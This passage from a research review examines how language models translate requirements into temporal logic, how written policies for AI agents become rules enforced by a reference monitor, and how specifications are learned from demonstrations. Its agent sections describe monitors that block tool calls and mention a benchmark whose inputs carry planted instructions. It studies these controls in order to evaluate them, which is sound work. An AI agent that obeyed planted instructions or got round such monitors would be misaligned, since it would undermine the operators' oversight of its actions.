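That experiment used short sentences. Ma and colleagues collected 112 longer requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that manages the thrusters. These averaged 44 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 in the academic benchmarks, and 63% had at least two layers of nested conditions.

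With a plain prompt, GPT-4o translated 49 of the 112 correctly, or 44%, although it found 98.5% of the propositions. Ma and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

- misread timing, such as a missing "eventually";
- confused conditions, especially "if" and "unless";
- flattened nesting, where a condition inside another condition loses its place;
- wrong variables, values or thresholds in the propositions;
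- requirements that were themselves ambiguous or left something out.

Misread timing and flattened nesting were the most common errors with the plain prompt. One requirement stated that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four navigation methods. GPT-4o's formula required the output to be set immediately and at every moment in that mode. The engineers meant to give the system time to choose, so the reference formula used F ("eventually").

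Their own system, REQ2LTL, uses the model to break each requirement into a tree, which an ordinary program then turns into LTL by fixed rules. The model first identifies the requirement's overall scope, such as "always" or "in valid mode", and then splits the rest into smaller and smaller parts until only propositions remain. With GPT-4o, REQ2LTL translated 99 of the 112 requirements correctly (88%), compared with 56% for nl2spec using the same model. Both the tree and the gradual splitting seem to be necessary, since accuracy fell to 65% when the model wrote LTL directly and to 59% when it had to produce the whole tree from a single prompt.

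Ma and colleagues attribute all 13 remaining errors to ambiguity or missing context in the requirements. Engineers corrected the errors within 10 minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which formulas were wrong. Nobody outside the project can repeat the test, because the requirements are confidential.

The reference formulas deserve some suspicion as well. One requirement stated that while the craft navigates with two inertial modules, its attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, "unless" the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula translates "unless" with the strong until, U:

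G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

This formula requires the switch or the GPS signal to come eventually. A flight on which the GPS never returns and both modules keep working would violate it, even if the computer averaged every reading correctly. GPT-4o wrote a different formula, which Ma and colleagues marked as wrong:

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The model's answer allows that flight and still requires the average whenever the craft uses both modules and neither exception applies, so on this point it is arguably closer to the English than the reference is. Two annotators wrote the references independently and a senior engineer reviewed them, but the strong until is an easy mistake to make. A score against a reference measures how well the model agrees with whoever wrote that reference.

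### Grounding the propositions

REQ2LTL's test involved little grounding, meaning the matching of loose descriptions to a fixed vocabulary. English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to measure grounding. It has three simulated settings (a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights), each with its own list of actions and objects. The benchmark's sentences refer to these indirectly. In the warehouse, for example, "long chair" refers to the object bench, and "glass for alcoholic beverage" refers to wine_glass.

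The table gives the results that *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports for three systems. NL2TL uses a large language model to insert the placeholders and a smaller trained model to choose the operators. It has no grounding step, so the researchers added one for the test.

| System | Correct with placeholders | Correct after grounding: traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
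|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 95–99% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
| Lang2LTL | 100% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| GinSign | 100% | 98% | 93% | 95% |

NL2TL and Lang2LTL got more than half of their finished formulas wrong in the warehouse, even though they appear to have nearly solved the problem if you look only at the second column.

NL2TL's true scores after grounding may be even lower. In the earlier benchmark paper, the best method for grounding warehouse sentences got every proposition in a sentence right only 13% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 46% of the finished formulas being correct. The paper's end-to-end scores are also almost identical to its results on a different test, which measured the share of formulas that accepted one good trace and rejected one bad one. That test is much easier to pass than equivalence, because a wrong formula can easily classify two traces correctly.

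GinSign improves grounding by narrowing the choices. A small language model first picks an action from the system's list, such as "deliver". The system's definitions specify that "deliver" takes an item and a location, so the model then chooses first from the items and then from the locations. It therefore cannot produce a formula that puts a location where an item belongs, or the reverse. GinSign has been tested only on VLTL-Bench, where the vocabulary is fixed and no setting has more than 175 objects.

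Even perfect grounding of this kind links the phrase "someone is in aisle 4" only to the symbol occupied(aisle_4), not to the sensor that determines when the symbol is true.

### Newer models and cleaner tests

More recent models do much better on short sentences. In *NEUROSTAR*, published in September 2026, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues report results for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on four existing benchmarks, using LTL for finite traces. They first audited the benchmarks and removed 18 pairs of sentences and formulas because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one benchmark, 76% of the test pairs also appeared word for word in the training data.

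On what remained, the two models averaged between 77% and 90% accuracy with an ordinary prompt containing five examples. Saha and colleagues then looked for ambiguous sentences. One told a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The reference formula allowed the robot to pass through the second place before reaching the first, but "first" can also be read as forbidding this. They dropped 60 pairs from two of the benchmarks because the strict and loose readings led to different formulas, and they reworded seven sentences in which a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt then rose from 86% to 93% on one benchmark and from 77% to 97% on the other.

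Some of this rise was inevitable, since removing disputed sentences also removes hard ones. But the rise still suggests that many of recent models' supposed errors are disagreements about what the English means. When the sentences are short and clear and the propositions are supplied, these models almost always choose the right operators.

Saha and colleagues also built a system, NeuroSTAR, that tries to do better than a single prompt. It works rather like PICK with a language model in place of the person:

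1. The two models each write two candidate formulas, one with little randomness in the output and one with a lot.
2. A program converts the candidates into automata and finds traces that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse.
3. A language model judges whether the requirement allows each of these traces.
4. The candidates' authors receive the verdicts and revise their formulas, and the cycle repeats until the candidates agree closely enough.

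NeuroSTAR scored 96% and 100% on the two cleaned benchmarks. The first has only 84 sentences, so NeuroSTAR's three-percentage-point lead over the ordinary prompt amounts to two or three sentences. Like PICK, NeuroSTAR cannot detect a mistake that all its candidates share. Its designers left this gap on purpose because, in their tests, the models were far more likely to all be right than to all be wrong.

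Neither Gemini 3.5 Flash nor Kimi K2.5 was among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the best current systems may score higher, though clean benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Their accuracy on long, ambiguous requirements would be more useful to know, but scores on clean sentences can't predict it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark normally pairs one sentence with one correct formula, but many ordinary requirements have several defensible translations. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant might have to come at the same moment as the request, at the next moment or at any later moment. Each reading has a different formula, and the sentence alone doesn't determine which is right.

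Scores depend on how researchers treat ambiguous sentences. Andresel and colleagues tested their system, which helps small language models write LTL, on 36 difficult sentences from the nl2spec project. The system got 18 right when only the benchmark's own reading counted as correct, and 23 when other plausible readings also counted. So 5 of the 18 answers first marked wrong were defensible. The researchers could not work out what one of the 36 sentences meant, even with the answer, because its English was so garbled.

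People who know what a requirement is for can often clarify its meaning. On the same 36 sentences, nl2spec translated 44% correctly on its own with OpenAI's Codex model and 86% after users corrected its partial translations. An organisation can also resolve recurring ambiguities in advance through the examples it puts in the prompt. The sentence "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" might apply when both a and b are false or when at least one is. Andresel and colleagues found that their system followed whichever reading appeared in a similar stored example. This makes translations more consistent, but a mistaken example could cause the same error in the translation of every similar requirement.

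Some phrases have no good translation into LTL. One spacecraft requirement said a function had to start "as soon as possible". The model used F ("eventually"), which Ma and colleagues counted as an error and changed to X ("at the next moment"). NeuroSTAR also used F for a Virginia traffic law that tells drivers to act "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and Saha and colleagues cite that formula as an example of the system's strengths. But F lets the driver put off acting until the end of the run, while X would require action at the next moment whatever the traffic. An accurate translation would need a definition of when conditions permit the manoeuvre, which is missing from both the sentence and LTL.

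Explicit deadlines are missing from these tests for a different reason. Ma and colleagues excluded requirements such as a response within 5 seconds because plain LTL cannot measure time in seconds. The other tests also use LTL or its finite-trace version, so together the tests provide almost no evidence about translation into STL. Robots need STL for distances and time limits, and it adds numbers and units that a model can get wrong.

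Real requirements also depend on one another. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements: every request must be granted, requests are never granted, and some request will be made. These contradict each other, which a consistency check should reveal. One version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the three formulas with "or" instead of "and". A run could then satisfy the combined specification by satisfying any one formula, so the specification was no longer contradictory. A benchmark that scores each sentence separately would have counted this translation as fully correct.

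Someone has to find the requirements before translating them. Danso and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to test a communication protocol but has only a long technical document that doesn't list the guarantees in one place. Their benchmark starts with the right sentences already picked out, so they regard their results as optimistic for the whole task.

The second half of the NeuroSTAR study comes closest to a realistic test. It used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with 9 in a typical benchmark, and refer to one another for definitions and exceptions. NeuroSTAR's four candidate translations had the same meaning for 87% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the laws, which showed that the laws were harder even before anyone scored the formulas. The laws also came without a list of propositions, so the researchers had another language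 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, draw up 352 from the text.

Nobody had written reference formulas for these laws, and checking each formula in full would have taken too long. Saha and colleagues instead took one of the shortest traces that each formula forbids and asked people whether it broke the law. Two people judged each trace, and a third settled disagreements. For 89 of the 106 formulas they could test (84%), the majority said the trace broke the law.

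This is a much weaker result than 84% accuracy, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. The check examines only one forbidden trace per formula, so it can catch a formula that is too strong only if that trace turns out to be lawful. Nobody looked at what the formulas allow, so a formula that was too weak, forbidding one obvious offence in a section and permitting all the others, would have passed.

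## What happens when written policies for AI agents become enforceable rules?

Researchers are also turning companies' written policies for language-model agents into formal rules that software could enforce immediately. These agents act by calling *tools*, which are software functions with named inputs, such as cancel_reservation. Usually the policy is just part of the model's instructions, and the model may overlook or misread it. In the newer design, someone translates the policy into formal rules in advance, often with another language model. A separate program, the *reference monitor*, then checks each tool call against the rules before the call takes effect. The monitor applies the rules the same way every time, so it also repeats any errors in them.

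In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. One of their rules for an airline's agent denies any booking that includes bags unless the customer has asked for bags. When the agent tries to make a booking, a monitor collects facts about the call, the user and the earlier conversation, and works out what the rules imply. It blocks the call if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, the monitor follows the operator's chosen default. This guarantees that calls the rules deny never run, as long as every call passes through the monitor and the facts it collects are accurate.

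### One sentence from text to decision

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) translates the policy of a car's voice assistant. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, one sentence of the policy requires it to "close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

A language model first classifies the policy sentence as an automatic action and links it to the tool that controls the air conditioning. In a second pass, the model links the rest of the sentence to the car's other tools. The resulting rule checks the window positions and requires a call to close each window whose position is above 20. If the required call doesn't match a real tool, the rule becomes advisory instead of binding.

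From then on, ordinary code applies the rule. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the code returns the proposal with the exact calls that are missing, which close the two front windows. Once the assistant adds them, the code approves the proposal.

Under the translated rule, one rear window stays 10% open. That is a reasonable reading of "close all windows if they are open more than 20%", but the sentence could also mean that every window should close if any one of them is open more than 20%. The translation uses only the first reading, so the system would treat closing the rear window as a mistake.

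### Which requirements can become rules

Many policies give a translator much less detail. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety policy, and 19 gave only goals with undefined key terms, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Five were unclear. Only seven stated requirements precisely enough to check an agent's actions against them.

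Hong and colleagues then judged whether program code could enforce each requirement in the policies of three agents. Two of the policies came from existing benchmarks. The third agent, which handles medical records, had no safety policy, so they used language models and an automated hazard analysis to generate one with 88 requirements. The table leaves out statements that were not requirements on the agent's behaviour or that made no sense given its tools.

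| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and nearly all of these needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm. The 74% reflects the researchers' own judgement of what is possible, not how accurately anyone translated the requirements.

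The remaining requirements were of four kinds:

- tone and style, such as staying neutral on medical questions;
- bans on made-up information;
- conversations with a set order, such as asking an airline customer for personal details before trip details;
- requirements that depend on common sense.

The last kind includes an airline rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". A customer who writes "this delay cost me a night in a hotel" may or may not be asking, and the tool data don't show which. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the rule with one that code could enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They describe this as weaker but more precise. It is also too strong, because it blocks compensation for a customer who writes "please compensate me".

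The in-car assistant has a similar problem. Code can check that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a yes, but it can't check whether the request was unclear enough to need one. Bouchekir and colleagues got their lowest score on ambiguous requests, where the assistant succeeded in all three attempts on only four of ten tasks.

Some requirements are enforceable in principle but need knowledge that the people writing the rules don't have. Hong and colleagues coded 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. The benchmark already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten required medical expertise, such as knowing which dosage units suit which drug.

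In this study, 20% to 78% of agent runs contained a violation when the rules were not enforced, and none did when they were. Enforcement was bound to eliminate violations because the same rules defined and blocked them, so this result is not evidence that the rules match the written policy. Task success is more informative, since rules that were much too strict would have made the agents fail their tasks. The success rate did not fall on any of the three benchmarks, and it rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant.

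### Lost exceptions, added numbers and missing data

Hong and colleagues wrote their medical rules by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate the same policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for authorization rules. A conventional program checks that the rules are well formed, use names that exist in the tools' definitions and don't contradict one another. Another language model judges whether they match the policy, and the first model revises them in response. Comments in the published rules show several differences between the rules and the policy.

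Some rules are stricter than the written policy because they omit its exceptions. When an entry looks like a duplicate, the policy requires the agent to confirm whether the user intends a new one. The Cedar rule forbids the duplicate because the recorded conversations contained nothing that marked such a confirmation. It treats two measurements as duplicates if they have the same type and value, so a nurse who takes a patient's temperature twice in a session and gets 37.0 both times can record only the first. The policy also allows the agent to retry a failed entry if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, but the corresponding rule forbids every such retry.

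Another rule adds a numerical limit that isn't in the policy. The policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs, while the rule forbids requests for more than 50 records. According to the comments, 50 is a rough boundary between narrow and broad searches, and legitimate requests in the recorded runs were typically for 10 records or fewer. The rule allows the agent to fetch 50 records when a doctor needs only one, but blocks a request for 60 even when the doctor needs them all.

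The policy also uses terms for which the tools have no data. It allows an agent to mark an order as urgent only if the user explicitly specified urgency. The tool call contains the order's priority but not the user's wishes, so a program searches the user's messages for words such as "rush", "stat" and "urgent". This search may miss the urgency when a doctor writes "she can't wait until Monday", and it wrongly matches "this isn't urgent".

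*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) translates the policy "Do not publish sensitive info" into ¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content) and uses a language model to decide whether sensitive_info is true. The formula is exact, but its result depends on what the model classifies as sensitive.

Much of the medical policy's meaning lies outside the Cedar rules. Cedar doesn't store earlier calls, so a separate program has to determine things like whether the user has confirmed an entry, then pass the answer to the rules as true or false. The automatic checks can establish that a rule handles `user_specified_urgency` as a true-or-false value, but not that the value reflects what the user specified. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language whose rules can refer directly to earlier events, so reviewers can at least see conditions about order in the rules themselves.

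### Why a high block rate can be a bad sign

Mondl and colleagues tested their rules by replaying recorded runs of the medical agent and counting how many Cedar would have blocked. They used six sets of runs, covering ordinary and adversarial tasks under three set-ups. In each set, Cedar would have blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. The researchers conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than those in the earlier work, which had hand-coded 23 of the 88 requirements.

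The claim about coverage is hard to confirm. The published files contain 19 rules marked as coming from the policy, and 20 more that a language model copied from the software of Hong and colleagues to make the comparison fair. According to the comments, the policy has 56 points instead of 88, so it is unclear how many requirements the 19 rules cover. Using 88 as the total also overstates how much the earlier work left out, since Hong and colleagues judged only 34 of the requirements enforceable.

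Even full coverage would not show that the rules are right, because a useless guard that blocked every write would also score 100%. Three of the six sets came from 300 ordinary tasks, such as ordering a medication, that were not designed to provoke a violation. Hong and colleagues report that the agent completed 67% of these tasks with the hand-coded rules switched on. Cedar blocked 167 of the 300 runs under that set-up. If these are the same runs, as they appear to be, the agent had completed its task in at least 67 of the blocked runs. It may have broken a requirement in some of them, but Mondl and colleagues don't report checking the blocked runs against the written policy.

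The rules also blocked runs in which the agent wrote nothing. Mondl and colleagues state that this can't happen, but by their own counts, Cedar blocked 173 runs in one set, and only 79 of those had attempted a write. The rule about tool errors, which blocked calls 346 times across the replays, may explain part of this. The policy requires the agent to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps, but the rule forbids every tool call while the last tool result is an error, even if the user has approved the next step.

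Another rule, which applied 280 times, forbids any order for a test or service whose priority is not "stat", meaning immediate. It is one of the copied rules, and the policy contains nothing like it. Together, this rule and the urgency rule block every order marked "routine" and allow an order marked "stat" only if the user asked for urgency. A check for contradictions would not catch this problem, because some orders still satisfy both rules.

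Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch off protections altogether. Palumbo and colleagues found that rules that block attacks similarly well can differ in how much they hinder ordinary tasks. They tested two sets of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. Fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded under either set, but the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one and 33.2% under the other, compared with 83.7% with neither set.

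### Agreement on every decision

A direct test of a translation would compare decisions instead of counting blocked actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets the standard that the text and the rules should agree on whether to authorize an action in every state the system can reach. Danso and colleagues checked this kind of two-way agreement between pairs of formulas, but here one side is in English. Because English is ambiguous, nobody can check the agreement directly, and any automatic judge will sometimes be wrong. The standard also has no definite meaning until someone decides what words such as "sensitive" and "trusted" refer to in the system's data.

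Palumbo and colleagues use two more modest checks. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement has at least one rule, and *faithfulness* means that every rule is supported by the text it is supposed to encode. The checks are meant to catch cases where a language model omits a clause, adds an unsupported rule, or misrepresents a condition.

Neither check requires the rules to agree with the policy on every decision. The medical rule against duplicates would pass the coverage check because the requirement has a rule. A faithfulness check should flag the limit of 50 records, but it could easily accept the duplicate rule, since the policy restricts duplicates and only the exception is missing. Both checks also need a person or a model to compare English with logic. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people judged whether formulas guaranteed a win, and they tended to approve faulty ones.

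### Faithful rules for a faulty policy

Rules that agreed with the text on every decision would also reproduce its mistakes. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the policy as written from the policy that the organisation actually needs. They define a gap as any combination of situation and action on which the two disagree. In airline and shop policies from a customer-service benchmark, they found three kinds:

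- **Unclear scope.** Travel insurance pays for cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the airline also meant to cover other unforeseen events.
- **A missing exception.** A shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product, with no provision for replacing a broken item with an identical one.
- **A false condition.** An airline compensates customers for a delay only if they want to change or cancel their booking, but it meant to compensate the others too.

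In all three examples, the written policy is too strong. A monitor that enforced the third policy perfectly would block compensation for a delayed customer who still wanted to fly.

Choi and colleagues tried to close such gaps by having an agent keep notes on how the policy applies to each tool. After each test run, a developer gives feedback and a second model revises the notes. On 21 airline tasks built around the gaps, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time with the written policy alone, 74% with the notes, and 90% with clarifications written by people. When the developer reported only a pass or a fail, with no explanation, the agent succeeded 31% of the time.

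The starting score is low partly because the researchers built these tasks from ones that four leading models consistently failed. The "needed" policy is also questionable, because it comes from the benchmark's answer key where the key contradicts the written policy, and other researchers have treated these contradictions as errors in the key. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn an unwritten requirement from feedback, but it does not measure how often real policies have such gaps.

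Learning from feedback can also make a policy too weak. After the developer gave feedback on the insurance case, the revised notes were so broad that the agent allowed an ineligible voluntary cancellation. A later task happened to expose the mistake, and the second model narrowed the notes to cover only unforeseen reasons.

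## What goes wrong when a specification is learned from demonstrations?

PolicyBank's agent picked up unwritten requirements from a developer's comments. Other systems have no written policy and infer a formula from examples of good behaviour. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes this as one of the two main ways to get a temporal-logic specification, along with writing one directly. Learning from examples is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to state the rule behind it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that apprentices can tell whether someone has done a task correctly long before they can do it well.

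Demonstrations alone never determine which formula is right. The formula "true" fits any set of good runs because it allows every run. A formula that allows only the runs seen so far also fits them. More good runs can reveal that a formula is too strong, because one of them may violate it. But every good run satisfies a formula that is too weak, so adding more never reveals that error. A learning method therefore needs a criterion besides fit for choosing between formulas, and many of its errors come from that criterion.

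### How three demonstrations can favour a rule by 64 to 1

Suppose a robot has 100 feasible paths across a warehouse. Rule A allows 40 of them, and rule B allows only 10 of those 40. Three people each demonstrate a path, and all three paths satisfy both rules. If people choose at random among the allowed paths, each demonstrated path had a 1/40 chance of being chosen under rule A and a 1/10 chance under rule B. Each demonstration is four times as likely under B, so the three together favour B by 4³, or 64 to 1. If A were the real rule, it would be surprising that nobody used the other 30 paths.

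Suppose that rule B is rule A plus a ban on one cell of the floor, which those 30 paths cross. If there is no ban, three people who choose paths at random will all miss the cell with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Their missing it would be decent evidence of a ban if someone had suspected that cell in advance, but a learning program searches through many cells. With 64 independent candidate bans like this one, the chance that at least one looks this convincing by accident is nearly two in three.

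People also don't choose their routes at random. If all the demonstrators keep close to the wall out of habit, none of them will enter the cell, and after ten demonstrations the calculation will favour the ban by about a million to one.

### Four ways to choose a formula

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use a general version of this arithmetic. For each candidate rule, they compare a, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, with r, the share of runs that would satisfy it if the robot acted at random. As long as a is at least r, the rule's score after n demonstrations is proportional to exp(n × D), where

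D = a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))

The principle of maximum entropy justifies this score, because it gives a model that assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond how often they satisfy the rule. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, a is 1 and D is ln(1/r). Three demonstrations then favor a rule with r = 0.1 over one with r = 0.4 by 64 to 1, as before. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when several nested rules accept the same demonstrations, the strictest rule scores highest.

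In one experiment, a simulated robot already had instructions to reach a charging tile without touching lava. An operator gave five demonstrations to convey one more rule, that a robot that has been in water must dry off before charging. The program picked out exactly this rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. The conditions were favourable, because the operator chose the demonstrations to teach the rule and the researchers designed the set of candidates to include it.

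Shah and colleagues, whose method dates from 2018, restrict the search to formulas built from three templates:

- G τ, for a condition that must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle;
- π → F ω, for a subtask that must eventually be finished if it is needed;
- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), for a subtask ω₂ that must not be finished before ω₁.

A prior distribution gives each combination of clauses a probability before any demonstrations are observed. Each extra clause then doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, so two extra clauses multiply the likelihood by 4 for each demonstration, or by 64 over three. When Shah and colleagues removed this advantage for stricter formulas, the method tended towards simple formulas that ruled out very little.

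Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, instead look for the smallest formula that accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones, so they need examples of both. They measure a formula's size by counting its distinct parts, and their program checks for a formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on. On 40 traces of a protocol by which computers elect a leader, it found a short formula showing that in the inconsistent elections, node 1 had committed to a leader before hearing from node 2. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) still defines the task as finding a smallest formula that separates the good traces from the bad.

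Small formulas are easier to read, but the smallest one that fits the demonstrations can easily be too weak. Suppose that in one good run, a person enters the robot's aisle at moment 1, the robot stops at that moment, and the person leaves. One bad run is the same except that the robot doesn't stop. If s means "the robot is stopped", the smallest formulas that separate the two runs are F s, "the robot is stopped at some point", and X s, "the robot is stopped at moment 1". Both allow the robot to drive at someone later.

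A second bad run, in which the robot stops in an empty aisle and then drives on as a person enters, rules out both formulas. The smallest remaining formulas include the intended G(p → s) but also F(p ∧ s), which only requires the robot to stop for someone once. Neider and Gavran's method does not rank formulas of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer unstated prohibitions from demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator's goal is known, such as reaching the exit by a short path, and work out which paths someone with that goal would probably take. If demonstrators consistently avoid a shortcut, it may be forbidden. The algorithm starts with no prohibitions. Among those that no demonstration violates, it repeatedly adds the one that rules out the paths with the highest total probability. It stops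 when adding another would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry add simple prohibitions one at a time because a program free to choose any set would ban everything that nobody demonstrated. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the program detected the obstacle, but it still banned three cells that were not part of it and missed some that were. A setting sensitive enough to catch the missed cells could have added more false bans.

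### Habits and slips

Shah and colleagues tested their method on setting a dinner table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one of the priors, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. That order was presumably just a habit, and four demonstrations broke it. Under the method's settings, one violation offsets about four compliant demonstrations, so the four violations offset only about 16 of the other 67.

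Shah and colleagues regard such extra orderings as harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. But a monitor using the same formula would reject a correctly set table if the person had put the spoon down first. With a different prior, the correct formula was always among the five most probable.

The paper reports more than 90% similarity between learned and correct formulas, but this measure weights all clauses equally. The correct formula for the table has 12 clauses: one protects the centrepiece, eight require pieces and three set the order. Adding the rule about the fork gives a similarity of 12/13, or 92%. Omitting the clause that protects the centrepiece, the only one about avoiding harm, would give 11/12, also 92%.

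The maximum-entropy score also tolerates slips. Suppose ten demonstrations all satisfy a rule with r = 0.4, but only nine satisfy a stricter rule with r = 0.1. The formula above still favours the stricter rule by about 4,500 to 1. This is the right result if the tenth demonstration contained a slip, but the learned rule is too strong if the demonstrator was doing something permitted though unusual.

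Scobee and Sastry's method has the opposite problem. It cannot learn any prohibition that a demonstrator has broken even once, so one careless step is enough to leave a real hazard out of the specification. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the approach to settings where actions have uncertain results and estimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

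Sometimes the demonstrator behaves correctly but the record is wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) assume that a faulty sensor may have changed up to k entries in a trace. Their program accepts a formula if it fits at least one possible correction of each trace, with a limited allowance for traces it can't fit. They tested it on the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next moment, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac).

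In three of four tests, the program returned G(ac → occupied), which means that the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This reverses the original rule. The learned rule is too weak because it allows the air conditioning to stay off in a hot, occupied room. It is also too strong because, if the last person leaves a hot room, it forbids the air conditioning from being on at the next moment, when the original rule requires it.

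Fahim and colleagues report that their formulas came closer to the originals than those of earlier methods, and call the results preliminary. In six further tests, the program recovered none of the original formulas exactly. It returned ¬x for G ¬x ("x never happens"), leaving out the "always" operator, G, as people often do.

### What the demonstrations leave out

A learner has no evidence about hazards that the demonstrators had no reason to approach. Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where paths ran from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden. Even with 100 demonstrations, the method missed this prohibition. Paths to the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move even if it were allowed, so the method didn't need a prohibition to explain its absence. The omission made no difference to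 that task, but the forbidden move would lead directly toward the goal for a robot sent from the bottom-right corner to the top-left.

The available propositions also limit what can be learned. Shah and colleagues assume they already have every proposition they need and a way to tell when each is true. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches a very large space of possible rules, but those rules use only a few propositions chosen in advance. If warehouse workers stop whenever a forklift reverses, and the system has no proposition for reversing, no formula it considers can express the workers' rule. A method that returns the highest-scoring candidate will still return a different rule, perhaps one about a part of the floor where forklifts often reverse.

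### Moving to a new setting

People usually want to use a learned specification somewhere other than where they recorded the demonstrations. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show why this can fail even with perfect demonstrators and unlimited data. A driver who avoids hitting trees must also avoid every state from which a collision is inevitable, such as being close to a tree at high speed. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same whether the rule is to avoid collisions or to avoid all of those states. Under idealised conditions, Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint learning recovers the larger set, which includes the states where a collision is inevitable and which control engineers call a *backward reachable tube*.

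The set of states from which a crash is unavoidable depends on the vehicle. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 20. If the truck uses the constraint learned from the car, it may be allowed within 15 metres of a tree at that speed, which is too close to stop in time. For a vehicle with better brakes than the car, the same constraint would be stricter than necessary.

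Learned rules can transfer when the change is milder. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns temporal formulas without templates by alternating between two programs. One searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that rejects as many of the robot's past runs as possible. The other trains the robot to maximise reward under that formula, which gives the first program new runs to reject. On four simulated tasks, this produced fewer violations than earlier methods. A learned rule about keeping a peg in contact with a hole during insertion also worked on a real robot with a tilted hole that had not appeared in the demonstrations. However, the search credits a formula equally for rejecting harmless and dangerous runs, so it can still favour rules that are too strong.

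### Bad examples, questions and hints

A bad run is most useful when a weak formula wrongly accepts it, because it counts heavily against that formula. Bad runs that every candidate rejects are much less useful. In the path example, rule A forbids 60 paths and rule B forbids 90. If someone picks bad paths at random, a path that both rules forbid is 1.5 times as likely under A as under B, so observing one slightly offsets the preference for strict rules.

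Examples of bad behaviour can also show that the system's propositions leave something out. If two runs look identical in those propositions but a person accepts one and rejects the other, no formula can fit both judgements. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) describes a common variant of the learning task that lets a formula misclassify a set fraction of the examples. This is sensible when labels are unreliable, but it can hide such contradictions.

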